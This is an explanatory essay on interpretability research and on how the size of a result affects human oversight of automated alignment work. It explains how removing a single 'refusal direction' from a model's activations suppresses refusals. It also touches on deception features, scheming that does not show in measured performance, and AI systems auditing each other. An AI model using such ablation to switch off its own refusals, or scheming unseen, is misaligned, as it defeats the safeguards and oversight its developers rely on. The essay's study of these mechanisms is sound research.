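# Compact interpretability findings and large feature catalogues as alignment knowledge

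## Two forms of interpretability result and why their size matters

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what information a neural network holds while it processes an input, and how it turns that information into an output. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure but not the computation that training produces, so researchers have to study that computation by experiment. They have done much of this work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and the results differ enormously in size.

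Some interpretability results fit in a sentence, while others are catalogues with millions of entries. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) shows that one direction in a chat model's internal activity largely controls whether the model refuses a request. The result held in 13 openly available models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), published a month earlier, presents lists of concepts extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. The longest list has 33,554,432 entries, including one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and another that responds to brain science. An entry in a shorter list responds to transit infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes.

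### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, several thousand long in a mid-sized model, and revises the list in a series of steps called layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation.

A layer has two parts. Its attention heads, often dozens of them side by side, move information between tokens: at the word "it", a head might bring over information from the noun that "it" stands for. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each token separately, transforming the information and often supplying remembered facts. Neither part overwrites the activation. Each computes a list of the same length, and the network adds that list to what is already there:

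activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes this sum out over all the layers and shows that an activation at any depth equals the token's starting list plus everything that heads and MLPs have added up to that point. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares it to a highway with many millions of channels, since every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Components far apart can therefore work together. For instance, an induction head continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, using information that another head added in a previous layer.

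### Features and directions

A feature is a unit of meaning encoded in a model's activations. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the token "dog", from which a model may extract the features "animal", "pet" and "has four legs".

Most interpretability researchers treat a feature as a direction. An activation of 4,000 numbers is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and a direction is a fixed vector in that space. How far the activation extends along the vector indicates how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues consider this a useful approximation rather than a law, because researchers have also found concepts that lie along curved surfaces or that require a nonlinear description.

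Suppose a model's activations consisted of only two numbers, and averaged (5, 5) on harmful requests and (2, 1) on harmless ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by that length gives (0.6, 0.8), a direction of length 1. Arditi and colleagues computed candidate refusal directions this way at many layers and token positions, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and then chose the best one.

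We measure an activation along the direction by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. The harmful average scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and the harmless average scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A new request with activation (6, 3) scores 6, so it is close to the harmful average along this direction.

Steering means adding the vector to an activation. Adding it to the harmless average gives (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5), the harmful average. When researchers steer a chat model this way, it starts refusing harmless requests.

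Removing the direction is one form of ablation. The researcher takes the activation's score, multiplies the direction by it, and subtracts the result:

- harmful average: (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)
- harmless average: (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)
- new request: (6, 3) − 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, −1.8)

The two averages are now the same because they differed only along the direction. The new request remains distinct because it also differed from them in another way, which ablation does not change. In a real model, Arditi and colleagues subtract the direction at every layer and token position so that no later component can restore it.

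The measurement shows only that activations along this direction correlate with harmful requests. Steering and ablation test whether the direction affects what the model does. This evidence is also limited, because the added vector may disturb several features at once. Barez and colleagues accept successful steering as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of the mechanism.

### Superposition

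A space with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but language models appear to represent far more concepts than that. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in a network small enough to inspect completely. The network had two dimensions in which to store five features of unequal importance, followed by a step that turns negative numbers into zero. When the features were present all the time, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

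In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour, as if the neighbours were faintly present too. It registers at −0.81 along the two far directions, which the zeroing step removes. If features are rare, two of them seldom appear together, and this interference causes less error than leaving three features out. Interference is easier to limit in large models, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

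Superposition would explain why a single neuron (one of the numbers inside an MLP) often responds to several unrelated things, and why researchers cannot identify a model's concepts by going through its neurons. But neurons can also respond to several features without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example with two features on perpendicular axes. If both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, even though the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, though it is widely used.

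### Compact findings and feature catalogues

A compact finding is an interpretability result that a researcher can state in a few sentences, remember and apply to new models. The refusal result and the account of induction heads are examples.

A feature catalogue is a large list of a model's learned features with labels. Researchers usually make one with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds the model's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. Fewer than 300 entries are active on an average token, so the description of any one token is fairly short, but the full list is long. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that were. Reading those once, at ten seconds each, would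 take one person about 16 working years.

Compact findings and feature catalogues differ in how much a person has to take in before using the result as a whole. Each catalogue entry may still have a short label, and searching a catalogue may produce a compact finding. Diagrams of a model's internal wiring fall in between, ranging from a handful of components to hundreds.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

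A result can be short, complete, general or useful without being the other three, although calling it "short" can suggest that it is all four.

A label can be short because it leaves out most of what it describes. In the Sonnet dictionary, the strongest responses of the entry labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" are nearly all to the bridge, but its weaker responses include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader's notes on the research, makes a good objection to such labels. It argues that the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the entry is active, and that naming entries after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security.

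A full specification contains everything another researcher would need to reproduce the effect and explain the behaviour. For refusal, that includes the several thousand numbers that define the direction in each model, the layer they come from and the token position at which to read them. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which applies the recipe to two newer models, reads the direction at the last token of the prompt in Qwen3-8B but four tokens earlier in Llama-3.1-8B. This is still a modest amount of detail, but a full specification must also explain how the model produces the direction and what later layers do with it, which the one-sentence version omits altogether. The description also grows as researchers study refusal more closely. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) divides refusals into 11 kinds and finds a distinct direction for each, although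 steering along any of them has much the same effect on behaviour. The one-sentence version therefore still works as a rule for intervening on a model, but it is not a complete account of refusal.

A result is universal if it holds across models. Researchers have found a refusal vector in many models, though they have to compute it afresh for each one. The Sonnet dictionaries describe one layer in the middle of one model, and a successor model needs new ones. Rai and colleagues warn that if findings do not carry over, researchers face a separate effort for every model and every task. According to Barez and colleagues, similar features and computational patterns recur in different models, but the stronger claim that models converge on the same internal representations rests on fragile measurements.

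How useful a result is for a decision depends on what someone can do with it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much an explanation improves people's accuracy at predicting a model's behaviour. If reviewers are right 60% of the time without the explanation and 70% with it, the gain is ten percentage points, whatever the explanation's length. The pentagon is short and exactly specified, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to release a chatbot. A single catalogue entry might help a great deal if it revealed that a model was deceiving its users. Templeton and colleagues found entries for lying and deception in Sonnet, but they caution against reading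 much into their existence, since a model may contain information about lying, or be able to lie, without actually lying.

### What size has to do with alignment

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and AI systems are doing a growing share of this research. If they come to do most of it, people can judge and direct the work only as far as they can absorb its results. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They argue that approving work without comprehending it is meaningless. People may also have little time to absorb the results. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*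 (2026) reports a view that most alignment work will happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months, though it disputes the reasoning behind that view. A researcher can read a compact finding in a minute, test whether it fails on another model and change the next experiment in response. If the result is a catalogue of 12 million feature labels, the same researcher has to read a sample or rely on an AI system's summary.

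Research can also be judged without reading its results. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it, and Anthropic has built research agents whose proposed fixes are scored by a benchmark instead of a person. Where such a test exists, a long result may do no harm. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much of alignment has no such test. They also point out that agents with the same weights and training data tend to make related mistakes, and that the relations between these mistakes are harder to spot when there are more results. A million labels from one labelling model could share one error. Short results can mislead reviewers too, because training on human approval concentrates errors where reviewers are least likely to notice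 them, and a neat sentence is easy to approve. Some important results may also have no short form, since some of the concepts a network uses may have no natural description in human language.

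## How short an explanation of a network can be

Anyone can shorten an explanation by leaving things out, so its length tells us little unless we also count what it gets wrong. Information theorists do this by measuring description length. Suppose you want to send someone a set of data. You send an explanation of the data, and then the corrections the other person needs to recover the data exactly:

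description length = bits for the explanation + bits for the remaining error

The best explanation of a network is the one with the smallest total length, counting both the explanation and the corrections it needs. A vague explanation is short but needs many corrections, while a very detailed one can add more length than it saves in corrections.

### What a catalogue costs a computer and a person

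Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this idea to sparse autoencoders. Instead of counting the error in bits, they set a limit on it and look for the dictionary that stays within the limit and needs the fewest bits. For each token, the message has to name the active entries and give the strength of each. If k entries are active in a dictionary of D, and each strength takes B bits, the cost is at most about

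k × (B + log₂ D) bits per token

where log₂ D is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to single out one entry.

Ayonrinde and colleagues use GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, as their example. One public dictionary for it has 25,000 entries, of which about 65 are active on a token. Each active entry takes 14.6 bits to identify and 7 bits for its strength, so describing a token takes about 1,405 bits. Sending the model's 768 raw activation numbers takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary could instead have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one entry would ever be active, but identifying it would take 1,999 bits, and adding 7 for its strength gives 2,006. They give 13,993, apparently because they multiplied 7 by 1,999 instead of adding them. With either figure, the ordinary dictionary gives the shortest description of the three, partly because it captures only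 93% of the variation in the activations, while the alternatives capture all of it.

The description of each token stays short even with a much larger dictionary. Suppose 50 of 1,000,000 entries are active. Listing them in order takes 50 × log₂ 1,000,000, or about 997 bits. Their order doesn't matter, which removes log₂ 50!, or about 214 bits, and leaves about 782 bits, few enough to fit in a text message.

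This only works if the recipient already has the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues count the dictionary as a fixed number of bits, which matters less as the number of tokens grows. For GPT-2, it consists of 19.2 million numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. On the figures above, using the dictionary saves that many bits after about 39,000 tokens, which is very little text for a computer to process.

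Reading all 34 million labels in the largest Sonnet dictionary, including those for inactive entries, would take a person about 22 working years at 20 words a label and 250 words a minute. Reading only the labels of active entries is also slow. Fifty labels come to 1,000 words, or four minutes of reading, for one token at one layer. At that rate, reading the labels for a 500-token answer would take 33 hours.

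Some of this length is avoidable. Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders to keep few entries active, and this can favour longer catalogues than description length does. Take two concepts that each occur on 10% of tokens, independently of each other. With one entry for each concept, an average of 0.2 entries are active per token. With three entries, for the first concept alone, the second alone and both together, the average is 0.19, so the longer dictionary looks better. But it takes more bits. If an entry is active with probability p, reporting whether it is active costs an average of

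H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The two-entry dictionary takes 2 × H(0.1) = 0.938 bits per token, and the three-entry one takes 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954. The third entry shortens the description only if the concepts often occur together. If they appeared together on 9% of tokens and separately on 1% each, the three-entry dictionary would take 0.598 bits per token.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the approach on images of handwritten digits, using dictionaries of several sizes that reconstructed the images equally well. The narrowest dictionaries learned small fragments, and the widest learned near-copies of whole digits. A medium-sized dictionary, whose entries were pen strokes that several digits share, gave the shortest description, which was also the easiest to understand. That is encouraging, but people already think of digits as strokes, and we have no such familiar parts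 for most of what a language model does.

A long catalogue might also shrink if its entries follow a pattern. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) places a lot of hope in feature families, sets of similar features that differ in one or two respects. For example, some language models have neurons that each respond to a particular token in a particular language. A catalogue covering 10,000 tokens in 20 languages would need 200,000 entries for these neurons, but "token X in language Y" describes them all. If most features belonged to families like this, researchers could replace much of a catalogue with compact findings. Olah calls the idea speculative, though he sees signs of such families in both image and language models.

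### How an explanation shortens a proof

An explanation can have a low description length and still fail on some inputs. A proof has to account for every input, so it is a stricter test of a short explanation.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP, and on average they answer correctly 99.92% of the time. The mechanism can be stated in one sentence: the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, so 63 receives roughly 480 times as much attention as 58.

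The most direct way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million of them. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the amount of arithmetic it requires, and by this measure the direct proof is very long. They shorten it by using their knowledge of the mechanism. The attention head outputs a weighted average of what it copies from each number, so a model that is right on certain simple sequences must also be right on mixtures of them. This leaves far fewer sequences to check. For the input 5, 20, 63, 12, it is enough to check the sequences ending in 12 that contain only 63, 12 and 5, or only 63, 12 and 20.

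An even shorter proof relies on the finding that attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on which number comes last. It groups all sufficiently small numbers together and assumes the worst case for the whole group.

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations (approximate) | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
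| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The model is the same in every row. The guarantee falls because a proof has to assume that whatever it doesn't explain does as much damage as possible. Suppose 1,000 unrelated errors each push an output up or down by 1. They mostly cancel, leaving a total error of typically about 32. Unless the proof shows that they cancel, it has to allow for a total of 1,000.

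Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified each of the model's weight matrices separately. Each simplification introduced only a small error, but the worst-case total was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, human-readable explanation for why such errors don't build up. If they are right, researchers could understand a network's main mechanism perfectly and still be unable to give a short proof that it works.

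The experiment also supports using proofs to grade explanations. Some of the short proofs replace the model's attention scores with a single pattern based only on the size of each number. When these proofs were equally long, they gave better guarantees for models whose scores were closer to that pattern. More faithful explanations therefore gave better results, although the relationship was fairly loose. The networks were far simpler than a language model, and the researchers couldn't find a shortcut for the copying step.

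### Why "never" seems to need a complete list

Developers would like to know that a model will never deceive its users. Finding some of the features involved in deception doesn't establish this, because there may be others. Elhage and colleagues argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a complete list of features would be a powerful tool for supporting such claims, since researchers could check every feature on it. This approach later became known as enumerative safety. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes a possible test, which a model passes if all its features are safe and desirable for the task and fails if any feature is harmful or has unknown behaviour.

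The best argument for large catalogues is that they might reveal dangers nobody had thought of, but this depends on their being complete. Elhage and colleagues value a complete list partly for this reason. If ten entries in a dictionary were involved in deception, someone who read a random 1% of the entries would have only about a 10% chance of finding any of them. Searching the labels is quicker, but it finds only what the researcher thought to look for.

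Even a complete list of features wouldn't be enough, since a model can have features for lying without lying. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest a subtler claim, that the features for deception play no part in particular circuits. To check this, researchers need to know how the features connect, and a million features form about 500 billion pairs. Templeton and colleagues say that a satisfactory analysis of the features they found in Sonnet would probably have to cover the circuits those features take part in, and that they have not shown any of the features to be useful for safety.

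The numbers are more manageable if each feature can be understood separately. For interpretability, Ayonrinde and colleagues require that the explanation of several features together be the sum of their individual explanations. If features interact in ways that their labels leave out, a person could read the whole catalogue and still miss important behaviour.

Compact proofs are another way to make a claim about every input. The proofs for the number-picking models use the main mechanism and assume the worst about the rest of the network, so a complete catalogue isn't strictly necessary. But a claim that a network never does something requires that worst-case allowance to be small, and a guarantee of 70% is far too weak to support it.

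### Whether a short, accurate description exists

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the search for short and faithful explanations may be hopeless. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, whereas an explanation a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built something much simpler. They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists don't try to predict by tracing every molecule. They also warn that compression discards unusual cases, which are often where the risks lie.

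Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is convincing when the aim is to explain a whole model in a paragraph, but weaker when the paragraph covers only one behaviour. The refusal result lets researchers predict the effect of removing one direction from a chat model, although it leaves out nearly everything else the model does and wouldn't help anyone build a smaller model. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend looking for roughly this kind of result. They favour representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without first tracing the individual components. Their essay is therefore a better argument against long inventories of parts than against compact findings.

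Comparing file sizes can also be misleading. Nobody can compress a terabyte of random digits, yet "these digits are random" covers everything important about them. Computer scientists distinguish Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the exact data, from sophistication, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that captures the data's structure and treats the rest as random. A network's weights could be almost impossible to compress and still have a fairly short structural description.

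A short description may also be useless in practice. A researcher at ARC, the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without any training data. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed is enough to recreate it. But to predict AlphaZero's next move from that program, you would first have to repeat the training. An explanation has to be reasonably quick to use as well as short, and making it quicker may mean making it longer.

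The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million tokens, and describing each occurrence takes 20 bits. That averages 0.00002 bits per token, so a dictionary could miss the behaviour completely and still meet a tight limit on average error. The problem may get worse as models improve. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* suggests that destroying 95% of GPT-2's circuits might change its output a great deal, while GPT-4 might still get most common predictions roughly right with the remaining 5%. A dictionary with a small average error could then miss most of what a large model does.

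In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) is more optimistic. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists study much messier systems without giving up. I don't think this settles much, because people also build cryptographic hash functions, which are deterministic and deliberately hard to predict without running them. Potts accepts that current methods may not be enough, and treats the objection as a reason to find better ones.

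*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* gives a more specific reply to an earlier critic. Engineers can calculate whether a bridge will stand by modelling its beams and joints. They can ignore the steel's crystal structure because it affects the bridge only through large-scale quantities such as strain. If networks separate into levels in a similar way, only a few high-level behaviours may be active on any token. Deception would be one of these, so researchers could check for it with little effort, without explaining every neuron. The essay presents this as plausible but doesn't claim that it is more likely than not.

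*The limited upside of interpretability*, a sceptical account, argues that running a complex AI system may be the most efficient way to predict it, but also that coarse descriptions have a realistic chance of predicting it robustly. There is thus some agreement that high-level descriptions are more promising than low-level ones, but it is much less clear that they would catch a rare and dangerous exception.

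### Explanations that people don't have to read

The difficulty of reading a long explanation matters only if a person has to read it. ARC is trying to develop explanations in mathematics instead of natural language, so that an algorithm can find, check and use them. Proof checkers already do part of this, since they can confirm that a proof is valid even if it is too long for anyone to follow.

ARC funded the work on compact proofs, but its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* concludes that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. It proposes using heuristic explanations instead, which assume that things are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. People already reason about the digits of π in this way. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but without a known pattern, a tenth is the best guess. In the example of the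 1,000 errors, a heuristic explanation would give an estimated total of about 32, which would change if someone found that the errors were related. When ARC tried this on the number-picking transformer, its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees. Unlike a valid guarantee, however, an estimate can be too high.

To compare heuristic explanations, ARC proposes a version of the two-part sum at the start of this section:

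total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

ARC illustrates this with a logic circuit that has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin flip, which is 1 bit, so the total is 256 bits. One explanation is that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. This takes 1 bit to state and reduces the remaining surprise to about 106 bits, for a total of 107. Another explanation is that one half of the circuit always gives the opposite value to the other half, so one of them is always TRUE and the OR gate always outputs TRUE. This takes 23 bits to state and leaves no surprise.

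The method also gives a reason to accept some long explanations. If a network has memorised a set of unrelated facts, a table of those facts may have the lowest total surprise of any explanation. A catalogue with millions of entries would then be the right explanation of that part of the network, and looking for a compact finding would waste time. The totals depend, however, on what we treat as random. The 1 bit counted above assumes that the last gate was equally likely to be AND or OR, and real networks have no obvious equivalent of that assumption.

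ARC hopes to have an algorithm build such an explanation while a network is training. Another algorithm would use it to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour, and developers would train the network to bring that probability down. The explanation could be enormous, because nobody would have to read it.

One reason to study a network's training is that the finished weights might be unreadable. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one could learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. A catalogue made from weights scrambled this way would be useless. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that such networks are possible but doubts that ordinary training produces them.

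The plan is at an early stage. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of an MLP more efficiently than running the MLP on samples, but this result holds only on average over networks with random weights. Trained networks contain structure that the algorithm would have to take into account, and the ARC researcher says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had already named finding sufficiently specific explanations as the likely main technical risk.

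Rare behaviour is a problem here too. A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, may not affect the model's measured performance. The algorithm would have to explain scheming without also spending effort on everything else that doesn't affect performance.

People would also have to trust a result they couldn't follow. Olah compares AI-generated interpretability to the computer-generated proof of the four-colour theorem, which no human can understand. He worries about relying on AI systems to audit other AI systems, because the auditor may be untrustworthy too. A fixed checking algorithm would reduce this worry, because it would apply the same test to every explanation, whoever wrote it. Someone would still have to define mathematically which behaviour is good and which is catastrophic, and the ARC researcher considers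 this the most neglected part of the plan.

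## Two short findings and the experiments behind them

Researchers have tested the account of induction heads for more than four years and the refusal direction for more than two. Both findings are still used, but both cover less than they first seemed to.

### How an induction head works

When a text contains the tokens "A B" and A later appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the opening of a Harry Potter novel. The name "Dursleys" takes up several tokens, and a model with induction heads is much better at completing it once it has already appeared in the text.

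Two attention heads in different layers do this together. Take the sequence A B C A, where the model has to predict the fifth token:

1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, adds a record of the preceding token to each activation. B's activation now also contains "preceded by A", C's contains "preceded by B", and the second A's contains "preceded by C".
2. The induction head, in a later layer, compares the second A with these records. Only the record at B matches, so the head attends to B.
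3. The induction head copies B's identity into the second A's activation, which raises the probability that the model outputs B.

The matching in step 2 is ordinary attention. A head scores every position, raises *e* (about 2.718) to each score, and divides each result by the sum of the results. If B scores 5 and the other three positions score 0, B receives e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + 3), or 98% of the head's attention.

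The rule works whatever A and B are, even if the model has never seen them together, which makes induction heads easy to find. Researchers give a model a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again. They then look for heads that, during the repeat, attend to the token that came after the current one the first time and raise its probability. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by this behaviour, not by the wiring that produces it, so the one-sentence description still holds when the wiring differs. In GPT-2 they saw signs of another version, in which the earlier head finds the previous A and passes on its position, and the later head attends to the token after it.

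### What the 2022 experiments established

Olsson and colleagues had a bolder hypothesis too. They proposed that induction heads, including looser ones that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions without any change to its weights. They measured it with the model's loss, which is −ln of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

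in-context learning = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

They calculated this for 34 transformers at many points in training. In models with more than one layer, it rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gave the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gave the 50th, since e^0.4 is 1.49. Induction heads formed in the same short period. The models' predictions also changed as expected from induction. They got better at predicting "Dursleys" and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" up to that point in the text.

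This evidence is only correlational. Olsson and colleagues point out that models might learn at this stage to combine heads from different layers, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time.

Two of their experiments went further. In one, they changed the architecture so that a single head could do the whole job. A head finds a token by means of a list of numbers called its key, and they let each head blend a token's key with the key of the token before it:

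new key = s × own key + (1 − s) × previous token's key

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models showed the improvement in in-context learning that they otherwise lack, and deeper models showed it earlier in training. In the other experiment, Olsson and colleagues removed heads from trained models more than 50,000 times. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads.

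They had no such ablations for their largest models, so there they relied on the timing and on a few striking examples from a model with 13 billion parameters. One head that passed the random-sequence test also attended to the matching word when the text repeated a sentence in another language. They tested another on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "June grape: 1", in which the digit depends on the categories of the two words. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same pair of categories.

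Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence:

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models attracted the most interest but has some of the weakest support.

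### Learning a task from examples

"In-context learning" has a second meaning. If a prompt reads "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a capable model infers the task and answers "Cairo". Researchers call this few-shot learning. Olsson and colleagues discussed both meanings and chose to measure the loss, partly because that didn't require choosing tasks. But literal copying can't produce "Cairo", because the word isn't in the prompt.

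In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The outputs of function-vector heads encode the task itself, such as "give the capital". To find these heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

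Induction heads and function-vector heads are different, but their scores are correlated. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads of each type had no members in common, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. Yet a typical induction head scored higher as a function-vector head than 90 to 95% of all heads. Removing the strongest induction heads therefore tends to remove some function-vector heads as well, and the effect of losing those can be wrongly attributed to induction.

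To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt left the top function-vector heads in place when they removed induction heads, and left the top induction heads in place when they removed function-vector heads. They tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing heads at random, while removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy substantially. On the 2022 loss measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, although the gap shrank as models grew. Most of the apparent contradiction between the two papers comes from the choice of measure.

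In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in models with about 3 billion parameters. They also found that the importance of induction heads depends on the model's design. Some models gain depth during training, when developers duplicate a block of layers, and others run the same block several times. Both kinds relied more on induction heads than an ordinary model did, for few-shot learning as well as for the loss measure. In the model that gained layers, 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads were descended from two heads in the original four layers. So a finding about how much induction heads matter in one model may not hold for a model with another design, even where the mechanism is the same.

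### Whether induction has to come first

Yin and Steinhardt noticed that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads. In the Pythia models, which were released with snapshots from throughout training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. No function-vector heads became induction heads. They suggested that induction might help models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism, and that researchers could check this by suppressing induction during training.

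For *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), Şahin, Feucht and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same text. They trained one normally. For the other, they ignored the loss on every token that the model could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the same pair of tokens. These tokens made up 32% of the text, so training rarely rewarded copying. At step 5,000, this model completed repeated random sequences 13% of the time, compared with 94% for the normal model. A third model, for which they ignored the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens, also scored 94%, so learning from fewer tokens doesn't by itself explain the failure.

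The model that copied badly still learned from examples. Across 34 tasks that require generating an answer instead of extracting it from the prompt, it averaged 19.5% and the normal model averaged 20.6%. In some of these tasks, the right answer can happen to appear among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues excluded such examples, the model that copied badly scored 22.1% and the normal model scored 15.1%, so the normal model had been getting some answers right by copying them. The abrupt improvement that Olsson and colleagues found never appeared in the model that copied badly. This improvement seems to mark the point at which a model learns to copy, and other forms of in-context learning can develop without it.

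The experiment weakens the stepping-stone idea but doesn't rule it out. Şahin and colleagues suppressed induction without eliminating it, and one head still became very good at finding matches. Both models also had low accuracy on many tasks, and the main comparison uses one training run of each.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in component for copying text. On one test, these models had four induction heads, while ordinary models of the same size had 13 to 15. Together, the two experiments suggest that models develop induction heads because copying is useful, and develop fewer when it isn't useful or when something else does the copying.

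### What induction heads still explain

The original finding has held up well as an account of copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters dropped to chance on artificial sequences when researchers removed all their induction heads. A model with 3 billion parameters did badly but stayed above chance, and removing the same number of other heads made little difference. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) found that removing induction heads damaged models' ability to recall a list in order more than removing random heads did.

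*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in all eight small models tested, with scores between 0.87 and 0.98, where a random head would score about 0.01. But removing the strongest head clearly affected copying in only three of the models, and in some cases removing the MLP in the same layer was at least as damaging. An explanation based on two attention heads leaves out whatever that MLP contributes.

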